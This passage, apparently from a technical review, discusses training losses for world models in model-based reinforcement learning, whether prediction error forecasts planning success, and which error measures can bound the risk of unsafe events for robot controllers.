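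The value estimate can also be wildly wrong about states unlike those in the data. Training may then move a prediction far from the real next state, to one whose estimated value happens to match. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the value loss with squared prediction error, weighting the error in each state variable by how steeply the estimated value changes with it. Training then always pushes predictions towards the real next state, but gives more weight to the variables that matter. According to Wei and colleagues, this loss stayed stable when early value estimates were inaccurate. It found solutions similar to those of maximum likelihood when the network was large, and did better than maximum likelihood with smaller networks or distracting variables.

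Many developers instead add a loss that trains the model to predict the next latent state. This gives the model something to learn before the value estimates are any good.

### Losses that remove real risks

Some value-aware losses are biased even when the value function is correct. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and the model can learn any probability q for the good state. If training compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one recorded outcome, the average squared difference is

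100 × (0.7 − 0.4q)

This loss is 42 at the true probability, q = 0.7, but only 30 at q = 1, so training pushes the model to predict success every time. The model then leaves out the 30 per cent risk of failure, although failures appear in the recordings and affect the reward.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that sampled value-aware losses are generally biased in this way when the model makes random predictions. These losses add the variance of the model's predicted values to the intended loss. A developer can estimate this variance by drawing several predictions for the same state, then subtract it from the sampled loss. In the example, the variance is 100q(1 − q), and subtracting it moves the minimum to q = 0.7.

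MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which causes a further problem. Even if the model is perfect, training often compares a predicted bad state with a recorded good one, or the reverse. This pulls the values of both states towards the average of 7, so the planner can no longer tell them apart. *λ-models* (2023) had already identified this bias. Subtracting the variance does not fully remove it, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately.

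In tests on 1,000 small random decision problems, the correction reliably gave the lowest value error except when the world was almost deterministic. It also clearly improved the performance of agents trained with a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoids, but made less difference on simulated dogs.

Most programs of MuZero's type avoid the bias by using deterministic models. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can still give the correct average value one step ahead in a random world. In the example, the model would predict an intermediate state worth 7. This is enough for a planner that maximises average value, but not for one that must keep the probability of failure below 10 per cent, because the predicted state contains no failure. The theorem also provides a separate model for each value function, so it does not imply that one deterministic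 model can serve several purposes.

### Training the differences between actions

A planner compares candidate actions from the same starting point, so a loss can target how their outcomes differ. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's squared error into the error in the average outcome over all the candidates and the error in how each candidate's outcome differs from that average.

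A prediction error shared by all candidate actions can still change their ranking. Many planners score an outcome by its squared distance from a goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two actions actually lead to 1 and −2, with squared distances of 1 and 4. If the model adds 2 to both outcomes, it predicts 3 and 0, with squared distances of 9 and 0. The ranking reverses even though the model gets the difference between the outcomes exactly right.

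Training with squared error on the differences can make a model understate what the actions do. If the predicted differences point only partly in the right direction, the model can lower its error by making them smaller. With a cosine of 0.5 between the predicted and real differences, the error is lowest when the predicted ones are half the size of the real ones.

Min and colleagues compared six training objectives on four simulated tasks, with three runs of each combination. Some objectives made the predicted effects of actions more accurate, most clearly for a two-jointed arm reaching for a target. They then used three of the objectives for planning, on 256 starting situations per task, and could not confirm any gain over ordinary squared error with the same amount of training. They also cite MCR, another method from 2026, which directly trains the ordering of the planner's candidates.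 That is closer to what a planner uses, but an ordering learned for one goal may not hold for another.

### New goals and missing hazards

Model A is an example of how a value-aware model may fail when the goal changes. Its predictions about collisions had no effect on the original reward, so training never corrected them. Grimm and colleagues proved that if part of the state does not affect the value of any policy in Π, a properly value-equivalent model can give that part arbitrary dynamics. They present this as an advantage, because the model can leave out details such as the background of an image, but it is a serious limitation for someone who later wants to add a safety constraint. If the company forbids routes with a collision risk above 1 per cent, a planner using model A will calculate that the corridor has no risk and choose it.

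Inspecting the plan would not reveal the problem either. Model A's rollout shows a robot that delivers its parcel in the dark without meeting anyone. MuZero's latent states need not correspond to any picture of the world, and a separate decoder could recover only what the encoder had kept. Wei and colleagues add that correcting such a model by hand is risky, since making it more realistic in a few states can stop its errors from cancelling out.

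One reply is to train on more than one reward. If 𝒱 includes a function that equals 1 when the robot has hit a worker and 0 otherwise, a value-equivalent model must predict the collision probability correctly for each route. Grimm and colleagues' 2020 results imply that the model is also correct for every weighted sum of deliveries and collisions, so the company can choose the penalty later. Min and colleagues cite a related method from 2026 that is exact for every reward linear in a chosen set of features.

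This covers only weighted sums of the chosen functions. In the corridor, the parcel arrives 90 per cent of the time and the robot hits a worker 20 per cent of the time. The probability of delivering without a collision could then be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent, so a model that gets both figures right can still be wrong about a reward for safe deliveries. For plans of several steps, the set must also include the functions the planner produces through further Bellman updates. The chosen rewards also give no protection against hazards that nobody thought to include.

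Training on many tasks may make a model more general without making it more accurate. TD-MPC, a family of control methods, combines losses for reward, value and the next latent state. In 2023 its developers trained one agent on 80 tasks. After fine-tuning on new tasks, it performed nearly twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. They did not examine whether its model had become more accurate. In an earlier study, researchers trained planners by imitation on several tasks and reported that the models remained "wrong yet useful".

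Mixed losses still train the model partly to predict things that do not affect the current reward. The developer has to decide how much weight to give prediction, and a rare hazard adds little to the average prediction error. If the encoder gives the same latent state to situations with and without a collision, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly and still carry no information about collisions. A developer who may later want to limit collisions therefore has to train the model to predict them from the start, for example as a separate output with its own loss, and has to collect data in which they occur.

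## Do prediction scores forecast success when world models are used to act?

A developer choosing between finished world models needs a score that predicts which one will work best in a planner. To test whether prediction error does this, researchers measure the error of many models, run the same planner with each, and compare the models' rankings by error and by success. They often summarise the comparison with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If error forecasts success well, the correlation is close to −1, because lower error goes with higher success.

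### Likelihood and reward

Developers train a world model to predict but then use it to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running cheetah. They scored each model by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded next state, and compared this score with the average reward a planner earned with the model over ten trials.

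Models with higher likelihood on recordings of an expert tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward. This may be because, by the identity behind the simulation lemma, only errors in states that the policy visits affect its value, and a score over the whole range mostly measures accuracy in other states.

A model can score well on data from the planner's own runs and still lead the planner to act poorly. Lambert and colleagues started with a cart model that earned the planner a reward of 176, close to the expert's level of about 180. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on data from those runs. The altered model had a slightly higher likelihood, but the reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials.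 The two models led to similar plans except for a sharp difference at one step. The experiment does not show how often such models arise in ordinary training, which does not search for them.

Likelihood was also a poor guide to when to stop training. For models trained on data from the whole range of states, the reward peaked and then declined while the error on held-out data was still slowly falling. As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. When they trained only on points very close to the trajectory, the planner did worse because the model had learned too little about what happens after a small deviation.

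### Fifty-five models of one grid

The two grid-world models with almost the same total error but success rates of 97 and 37 per cent come from a larger experiment, in which Wang and colleagues compared 55 models of that grid. Forty-eight of the models apply the true rules and add noise, at one of eight levels on the six relevant variables and one of six levels on the irrelevant ones. The planner made 300 attempts with each. The other seven are neural networks trained on recorded moves.

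Their measure of relevant error averages the following sum over a ten-step rollout:

sum over variables j of w_j × (predicted value of j − actual value of j)²

The weight w_j is zero for irrelevant variables, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights on all twelve variables give the total error. Wang and colleagues derived graded weights from the exact value function by calculating how much a state's value changes on average when only variable j changes. Equal weights on the six relevant variables ranked the models as well as the graded weights did.

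| Models | Number | Rank correlation of total error with success | Rank correlation of relevant error with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| True rules with added noise | 48 | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| Neural networks | 7 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

The contrast in the first two rows results largely from the experiment's design. The planner uses only the relevant variables, so noise on the others cannot affect it, and the correlation for total error depends on how much irrelevant noise the experimenters add. Among the eight noisy models with no irrelevant noise, total error ranks success exactly as well as relevant error does. The experiment shows that total error can be nearly useless for ranking planners, but the correlation of −0.25 is not an estimate of how well total error performs on the models developers train.

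The seven networks are closer to ordinary practice, and neither measure correctly forecast which of them would succeed more often. Both measures ranked them in the same order, and the networks with larger errors tended to succeed more often, although with only seven this could be chance. The network with the lowest error succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, and the one with the highest error in 70 per cent. The training loss of the lowest-error network had left out the irrelevant variables, and in longer rollouts its predictions drifted away from anything in the training data.

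A separate network had a small average error on every variable, yet the agent using it never reached the goal. The network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely include picking up the key. At the moment of a pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the door opens only above 0.5, so every plan that led through the door appeared to fail. Over the whole test, its average error on this variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a more capable network. The best of the seven networks, with 79 per cent success, was trained with a loss that gave extra weight to pickups and door openings.

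How long an error lasts can matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues held the strength of the noise on the relevant variables fixed and varied how much it persisted from one predicted step to the next. At one strength, the success rate was 67 per cent with independent noise, 48 per cent with moderately persistent noise, and 74 per cent with very persistent noise. They suggest that replanning from the true state at every step partly compensates for lasting offsets.

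The measure also requires knowing which variables are relevant. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from a learned value function, about 40 per cent of the weight fell on irrelevant variables, and the resulting score was no better than total error. Treating just one irrelevant variable, the fixed colour, as relevant weakened the rank correlation over the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm, but only because the noise affected all six equally. An alternative score, based on the difference in value between predicted and actual states, also reached −0.98. This score is similar to value equivalence, but it requires the exact value function, which is rarely available outside small worlds.

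### Errors that all candidate plans share

The split that Min and colleagues make between error shared by all candidate actions and error in how their outcomes differ needs no list of relevant variables, so it also suits models that predict encoded camera images. To measure both parts, they restore the same starting state in a simulator again and again and run a different candidate action sequence each time. For candidate j, let z_j be the encoding of the real outcome and p_j the model's prediction, and let z̄ and p̄ be their averages over all the candidates. Then

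average of ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² is the shared part, and the last term is the differing part. The split is exact because deviations from an average add up to zero, which removes the cross term.

Suppose two actions lead to positions 0 and 2, the goal is at 0, and the model predicts 5 and 4. The planner wrongly picks the second action because its predicted position is closer to the goal. The predictions are too high by 5 and 2, so the mean squared error is (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. The average overestimate of 3.5 accounts for 12.25 of this, and the difference between the two errors accounts for the other 2.25. Subtracting 3.5 from both predictions gives 1.5 and 0.5, which removes most of the squared error, but the planner still picks the wrong action. Correcting only the difference gives 3.5 and 5.5, and the planner then picks the right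 action even though the mean squared error is still 12.25.

To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), reaching with a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a cube (Cube). They used 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates per state. They corrected one part of the error at a time using the true values, then checked how well the corrected model ranked the candidates by their real distance from the goal and how good its 30 top-ranked candidates were.

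The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of these 14, correcting the smaller, differing part improved both the ranking and the favourites more than correcting the shared part did. The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one of these measures, and in none did correcting the shared part lead to clearly better choices. The contrast was especially sharp for the model DINO-WM on the Reacher task, where the shared part made up 92 per cent of the squared error in an earlier sample of 64 starting states. Removing it raised the rank correlation between predicted cost and real distance only from 0.63 to 0.64, while removing the other 8 per cent raised it to 0.84.

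These corrections use the true outcomes, so no planner could apply them while acting. They also use unequal amounts of information. Correcting the shared part takes one true average, while correcting the differing part takes 300 true deviations, so we can't tell from the result which part would be easier to learn. The shares also depend on which candidates are compared. The 300 candidates came from the last round of a search, when candidates tend to resemble one another. With four candidates per start, drawn differently, the differing part was larger in 15 of 16 cases.

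A fifth model, LeWorldModel, gave the opposite result on two of four tasks. In a separate test with 64 starting states per task, Min and colleagues corrected either the shared or the differing part of the model's error, then averaged the actions of the 30 candidates it ranked highest and carried out the averaged action. On PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared part led to better real outcomes than correcting the differing part. The other two tasks showed no clear difference. This test used a different model, different starting states and a different way of choosing the action, and nobody has separated their effects.

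The tests that found no confirmed planning gain from the new training objectives were imprecise. On Reacher, one objective reduced LeWorldModel's error in the differences by 8.4 per cent compared with ordinary training. The planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, so the test could have missed a modest gain or loss. On PushT, 500 more updates with ordinary squared error reduced the error in the differences, but the success rate fell from 89 to 82 per cent.

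### A model that makes its own target easy

A model that predicts encoded images can also lower its error by making the encodings simpler. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps the encodings of different images spread out. Without it, the encoder can give nearly the same encoding for every image, which makes the next encoding trivial to predict. Min and colleagues report that removing this term cut the squared prediction error by more than a factor of ten thousand but made planning much worse.

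| Task | Success with the term | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 56% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, but the drop on PushT is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is extreme, and a developer would notice a collapse this complete. The result also means that errors in two models' own encodings are never directly comparable, because each encoder has its own scale and preserves its own set of differences between images.

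Even within one healthy training run, lower prediction error came with little improvement in how well LeWorldModel's predicted costs tracked real distances. Between the first and tenth passes through the data, its error fell by 82 per cent on PushT and 68 per cent on TwoRoom. The rank correlation between predicted costs and real distances rose only from 0.06 to 0.19 on PushT and did not clearly change on TwoRoom.

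### Good-looking video and successful robots

Developers of video models often score them by how their output looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models help an agent act. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each plan's predicted outcome, and the agent picks the plan whose video looks best for the task. The agent then acts, observes the result and repeats the process.

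Without a world model, an agent guided by a large vision-language model recognised 50.3 per cent of objects that were partly hidden or seen from awkward angles. With a video model as its world model, it recognised between 55 and 65 per cent, depending on the model. Models that generated more attractive images did not reliably help more. Fine-tuning one video model, Wan2.1, on recordings of actions and the views that followed raised its figure from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent. Adding more of this data helped more than switching to a newer video generator.

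Success did rise with controllability, which World-in-World measures by how closely the predicted views match the views the agent would really have seen after the same actions. Controllability is a prediction score, so this result supports judging a world model by whether its predictions follow the agent's actions rather than by how good they look.

World models helped little when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best one raised the agent's success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, about four more successes in 200 attempts, and several others made no difference or lowered it slightly. Their videos often missed details of contact and friction, which a grasp depends on.

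In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 14 video models on two-armed robot tasks. They averaged 16 measures of video quality, including sharpness, smooth motion, physical plausibility and instruction following, into one score. The score's Pearson correlation was 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating training data, and 0.360 with success when the models were used to plan actions.

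The planning correlation of 0.36 is weak evidence because Shang and colleagues tested only six models as planners. With six points, that figure is statistically compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.9. In the planning test, the world model generates one video of the task from the first image and an instruction, a second network works out which actions would produce that video, and the robot carries them out. The test therefore doesn't cover planning in which an agent compares predicted outcomes. A failure may also come from the second network as well as from the video.

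The six models succeeded in 1 to 20 per cent of attempts at adjusting a bottle and 19 to 35 per cent of attempts at clicking a bell. A robot policy trained directly on real data succeeded in 77 and 66 per cent, respectively. TesserAct was the best of the six on the bell but the worst on the bottle, so even success on one task did not reliably predict success on the other.

### Testing policies inside a world model

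Some developers use a world model to test a finished policy instead of to plan. The policy acts on generated images, the model generates the next ones, and the developer counts how often the policy succeeds. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared these success rates with those on real robots, using three policies on four tasks. Across the 12 policy-task pairs, the correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.95 for the paper's own model. It was 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, two other world models.

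Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. When the training data contained few failures, the model tended to turn missed grasps into successful lifts. On the ProWorld team's fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10 per cent would appear to succeed 26 per cent of the time. Adding simulated failures to the training data lowered that figure to 19 per cent but hardly changed the correlation, which rose from 0.93 to 0.95. The model is therefore much better suited to choosing between two policies than to deciding whether a weak policy is reliable enough to use.

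A world model that works well as a test environment in one study may not do so in another. When Shang and colleagues used Ctrl-World to test five versions of one policy, the success rates it produced closely followed those from a physics simulator, although they were consistently too high. In the ProWorld comparison, which used real robots and different policies, the same kind of model did worst. Shang and colleagues had fine-tuned the world models in their study on data from that simulator wherever training code was available, which may explain part of the difference.

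The policies in the 12 pairs were also not optimised against the world model, so the correlation of 0.95 may not hold for a planner that exploits the model's errors.

### Evidence in favour of predicting encodings

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four video encoders of the same size. Two versions of V-JEPA learned by predicting the encodings of missing parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 learned by reconstructing pixels, and VideoPrism by matching videos with text and filling in masked parts. The researchers froze each encoder, attached the same kind of action-conditioned predictor and planner, and used the combined system to control a simulated robot.

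The planner succeeded in nearly every episode with either version of V-JEPA, but failed in most episodes with the other two encoders. The V-JEPA models also kept a usable success rate when the images were noisy or partly covered, and their predictions carried over to a manipulation task absent from the predictor's training data.

Tests of the encoders alone forecast planning success only when they measured whether an encoding still separated one action from another. VideoPrism's encodings barely changed when parts of the video were missing, with a similarity above 0.98 even under the most severe covering. Yet a classifier reading those encodings recognised the action in only 2.7 per cent of the clips. For V-JEPA 2.1 the figure was 46.1 per cent, although its encodings changed more when the images were degraded.

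The study compares four released encoders that fall into two groups and differ in training data as well as in method. Alrasheed and colleagues partly addressed the difference in data by including an older V-JEPA model, which had seen about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2 and closely matched it in the tests of the encoder. The study is good evidence that some encodings suit planning much better than others, but it does not establish that, among models that all predict encodings, the one with the lowest error will plan best.

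### Is the model or the search at fault?

A planner can fail because its model predicts badly, because its search never considers a good plan, or because it measures progress towards the goal wrongly. Researchers can separate these causes by replacing one component with an error-free version and keeping the others fixed. In the grid world, the planner fails in 3 per cent of attempts even with a noiseless model, so those failures have other causes. The failure rate is 60 percentage points higher with the second noisy model, and that increase is due to the model's errors.

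Min and colleagues did the same for LeWorldModel by scoring each of 300 candidates twice, once from the predicted outcomes and once from encodings of the real outcomes. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the real distance from the goal, along with the success rate of the complete planner, which they measured separately on 256 episodes per task.

| Task | Score from predicted outcomes | Score from real outcomes | Success of the planner |
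|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 | 89% |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 | 64% |

On Reacher, nearly all of the loss in ranking comes from prediction errors, because perfect predictions would rank the candidates almost perfectly. On Cube, perfect predictions would not help at all, so a developer could not fix failures there by training a more accurate predictor. The distance between encodings has almost no relation to how far each of these candidates leaves the cube from its goal, and the same was true of all five models that Min and colleagues tested.

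The last column shows that such rankings can be a poor guide to planning success. The planner did worst on the task where its model ranked candidates best, and it succeeded in 64 per cent of episodes on Cube with a ranking no better than chance. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the candidates come from the end of a search that had already discarded most of the bad plans, so ranking them tests only fine distinctions among the plans that remained.

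The system that proposes plans can matter more than the world model used to evaluate them. World-in-World ran each task with a weaker policy and with a vision-language model, and added the same world model to both.

| Task | Weaker policy alone | With world model | Vision-language model alone | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 39.0% | 63.0% | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Finding a place from a photograph | 2.1% | 22.9% | 35.4% | 45.1% |
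| Handling objects | 24.0% | 44.7% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The world model fully made up for the weaker policy in recognition but fell far short in navigation, where the vision-language model without a world model found the place more often than the weaker policy did with one. In object handling, the same world model could look good or useless depending on whether the policy it was paired with left room for improvement.

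With one fine-tuned video model, raising the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased success in recognition from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. This 7.6-point gain is larger than most of the differences between video models in the same test, so when one model gets more simulations than another, readers can easily mistake the benefit of extra search for a better model. In Jia and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, by contrast, using four times as many samples produced plans with lower predicted cost, but their real cost was mostly no lower.

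Search and model error also interact, so researchers cannot always attribute a fixed share of the failures to each. Wang and colleagues tested the same grid-world models with a planner that looked one, two or four moves ahead. Noise on irrelevant variables was harmless at every depth, but noise on relevant variables accumulated over the rollout and did more damage the further the planner looked. Some models were accurate enough for a planner looking one move ahead but not for one looking four. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report a model's error together with the task, the planner and the search depth.

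## Which measures of model error bound the risk of an unsafe event?

A planner that succeeds in 97 per cent of its attempts can still be too dangerous to use if someone gets hurt in the other 3 per cent. In success rates, average returns and regret, good outcomes offset bad ones. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per trip, loses 1,000 points for a crash, and crashes on one trip in 1,000. Crashes then lower its average by only 1 point per trip. A planner that maximises the average would choose a route with twice as many crashes if each trip earned 2 points more.

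Reinforcement-learning researchers often keep safety separate from reward by giving each violation a cost and requiring the average total cost to stay below a budget. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this replaces a guarantee that a constraint always holds with a guarantee about averages. If every violation costs at least 1, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the average total cost, so a budget of 0.01 limits the risk to 1 per cent per trip. Discounting weakens this limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.13, so the same budget allows more than seven times as many violations at that step.

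A hard constraint must hold at every step, and meeting it now does not ensure meeting it later. A car heading for a wall two metres away at 100 kilometres per hour has not hit it yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set, a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves under its controller once it is inside.

### Room for error around a planned path

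Suppose a world model's prediction of a robot's position is never wrong by more than w = 0.01 metres per step, anywhere in some region. The robot follows a planned path and uses feedback to correct deviations from it. If each step multiplies an existing deviation by a factor a and adds at most w, the deviation d after k steps satisfies

d(k + 1) ≤ a·d(k) + w, and hence d(k) ≤ w(1 − a^k)/(1 − a)

for a robot that starts on the path. If feedback shrinks deviations by a factor of 0.9 per step, the total stays below 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 metres, however long the trip. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.2, they can reach 1.87 metres after 20 steps. The model's one-step error is the same in both cases.

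The planner can use this bound to tighten its constraints. If it treats every obstacle as 0.1 metres larger on each side, the real robot stays clear of the true obstacles. Engineers call the region around the path a tube. Like the stability margin b, the bound depends on how the model's error compares with what the feedback can absorb, but it is measured in metres.

Schoellig and colleagues describe the general property behind this, input-to-state stability. They treat model error as a disturbance and bound the distance from the target by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting distance and shrinks over time, while the second depends on the largest disturbance and does not shrink. For the robot with a = 0.9, the first term is 0.9^k times the starting distance and the second is 10w.

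The bound fails if the feedback is weaker than the calculation assumes. Suppose deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step without feedback, and the controller subtracts 0.3 times the deviation at each step, which gives the factor of 0.9. At a deviation of 0.1 metres, the controller must correct 0.03 metres per step. If the motors can correct only 0.02 metres, a run of errors in the same direction takes the robot past 0.1 metres on the 17th step, and the deviation keeps growing. The planner must therefore reserve some of the motors' capacity as well as some space.

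The bound also requires an upper limit on the error that holds throughout the tube. The largest error in a recording may be too low to serve as that limit.

### Errors that point towards danger

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V always falls as the system moves, the system settles at the target. When a model f̂ predicts the rate of change of the state and the model's error is e, the real rate of change of V is

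∇V·f̂ + ∇V·e

where ∇V is the gradient of V, the direction in which V rises fastest. Only the component of the error along the gradient counts.

Let V be the squared distance from a robot to its target. The robot is 1 metre away, and the model predicts that it is approaching at 0.5 metres per second. If the model's velocity error is 0.8 metres per second sideways, V still falls at the predicted rate at that moment. If the error is only 0.6 metres per second but points away from the target, the robot is actually retreating. Over a step of finite length, a sideways error also matters, though less, because the sideways motion leaves the robot slightly further from the target than predicted.

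Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control*, work out where a controller needs data. They model the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process and weight the model's uncertainty at each state by the gradient of the Lyapunov function V. This shows how dense the data must be near that state to prove that V decreases there.

Near the target, even a small model error can prevent such a proof. If the robot approaches at half its remaining distance per second and the model can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, V is guaranteed to fall only while the robot is more than 0.2 metres away. We can then guarantee only that the robot comes within 0.2 metres of the target.

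Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, give an explicit condition for a learned model. The controller brings the real system within a radius r of the target if

(L + L̂)·δ + e < α·ε·r²/M

The model's largest error on the recorded data is e, and δ is the largest distance from any state-action pair the controller may use to the nearest recorded pair. L and L̂ limit how sharply the real system and the model, respectively, can change. On the right, α and ε describe how fast V falls in the model, and M is the steepest gradient of V outside the radius.

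If L + L̂ = 4, δ = 0.05, e = 0.01, and the right-hand side is r²/2, the guaranteed radius is 0.65. Halving the gaps between recordings reduces it to 0.47. Making the model ten times more accurate on the recorded data reduces it only to 0.63, because passive prediction error, even in its worst-case form, is the smaller part of this bound.

Min, Richards and Azizan train the model, the controller and V together, and adjust the model so that the controller always stabilises it. The controller stabilises the model even with untrained networks with random weights, so stability in the model is not evidence that the real system is stable unless the condition above is met.

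A control barrier function b does for constraints what V does for stability. It is positive at acceptable states and negative at unacceptable ones, and the controller must not let it fall too quickly. For example, let b be the clearance between a robot and a hazard, and require that

b(next state) ≥ 0.95·b(current state)

so that the robot uses up at most 5 per cent of its remaining clearance per step. If the model is exact, the robot never reaches the hazard. If each step takes the robot 0.02 metres closer than predicted, a robot that starts 1 metre away can reach the hazard in 25 steps, although every planned step met the condition. Requiring a predicted clearance of at least 0.95b + 0.02 restores the guarantee. Errors parallel to the edge of the hazard need no allowance.

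The offline planner that Younger tested on simulated robots applies this condition, with the same 5 per cent limit, at every step of each plan. It uses successive convexification, which replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the resulting simpler problem exactly, and repeats from the improved plan. A learned network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. In the main comparison, 21 per cent of the planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25 per cent for planners that used only random search. This difference could be due to chance. When the planner started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, 58 per cent of episodes ended in a violation.

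Requiring a wider buffer around hazards reduced violations on the simpler task from 57 per cent with no buffer to 7 per cent with a buffer of half a metre. On a more crowded task, violations fell from 37 to 13 per cent with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 per cent at half a metre, where the planner often found no acceptable plan nearby.

In most of these accidents, the robot followed a plan that already broke the barrier condition in the model's predictions. This was true of between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations when the buffer was at least 0.1 metres. The robot carried out those plans because it had no fallback. A reliable way to stop might have removed this cause of failure, but a better model would not have.

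### From one-step probabilities to the risk of an accident

The simulation lemma also covers accidents. If a violation counts as 1 and a safe episode as 0, the bound for plans that receive a single score at the end applies. Over H steps,

|real probability − predicted probability| ≤ H·e

where e is the on-policy total variation error per step.

Suppose an operator tolerates a violation in 1 of 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the model predicts no violations. For the bound to guarantee this, the error per step must be at most 0.0001/100, or one in a million. With an error of 1 per cent per step, the bound is 100 per cent, and even the tight form, 1 − (1 − e)^H, allows a risk of 63 per cent.

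An error this small is very hard to establish by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an event has a probability below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials in which it never happens. For a probability of one in a million, that is 3 million steps. Running the policy itself for 30,000 episodes without an accident also takes 3 million steps, and it would establish the tolerated risk directly. The bound therefore reduces testing only if some of the confidence in the model comes from another source, such as known physics.

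Total variation counts errors that don't affect the risk of an unsafe event, just as it counts errors that don't affect value. If only one part in 10,000 of a 1 per cent error moves probability between safe and unsafe outcomes, the error adds one in a million to the risk per step. But the developer can only use this smaller figure if they know which part of the error is harmless.

### When every real path has a counterpart in the model

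Antoine Girard and George Pappas took a different approach in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (2007). Instead of measuring the error of single predictions, they pair states of the real system with states of the model. The pairing is an approximate simulation relation with precision δ if it meets two conditions:

- Paired states look the same to within δ, for example in position.
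- Whatever the real system does next, the model can make a move that leads to another pair.

Every path of the real system then stays within δ of some path of the model. If an engineer can show that every path of the model stays more than δ from every hazard, the real system never enters one.

For the robot with shrinking deviations, a real position and a planned position can form a pair whenever they are within 0.1 metres of each other. One step later they are at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1 metres apart, so they still form a pair. With a growth factor of 1.2, no maximum distance δ guarantees this, because 1.2δ + 0.01 is always greater than δ.

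The second condition applies in one direction only. A model that can do things the real robot can't is cautious, but it is dangerous for the model to leave out something the robot can do. For example, if the model's wheels never slip, it has no move to match a real skid, so checking all of its paths gives no protection against skids. Proving the condition requires equations for the real system or firm limits on what it can do. Recordings can disprove a relation but cannot prove one.

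*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that work on encoded, or latent, states. The method compares the latent state the model predicts with the encoding of the state the real system reaches. If the mismatch is small enough, a Lyapunov or barrier function found for the latent model also holds for the original system. The barrier function needs a safety margin proportional to the largest mismatch. The paper demonstrates the method on balancing a pole on a cart and keeping two vehicles from colliding.

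An encoder can predict its own outputs well and still map a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, therefore adds a second margin, the fibre defect, which is the largest drop in safety from a reference state to any other state with the same latent. For example, if a state with an obstacle 1 metre away and a state with an obstacle 0.2 metres away share a latent, the defect is 0.8 metres when the first is the reference.

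The paper tests 60 learned encoders on a task where a cart must stay on its track. Thirty had ordinary training, and the other thirty were trained with an additional loss to make the latent retain safety information. The cart stayed on the track with all but one encoder. The estimated fibre defect indicated which encoders could support a usable safety bound, but the latent model's prediction error did not. Of the encoders trained with the additional loss, 29 of 30 supported such a bound, compared with none of the 29 working encoders with ordinary training.

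### Conformal prediction and the planner that breaks it

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a limit for the next one, without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a developer measures a model's error on 99 new transitions and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the limit at most 5 per cent of the time.

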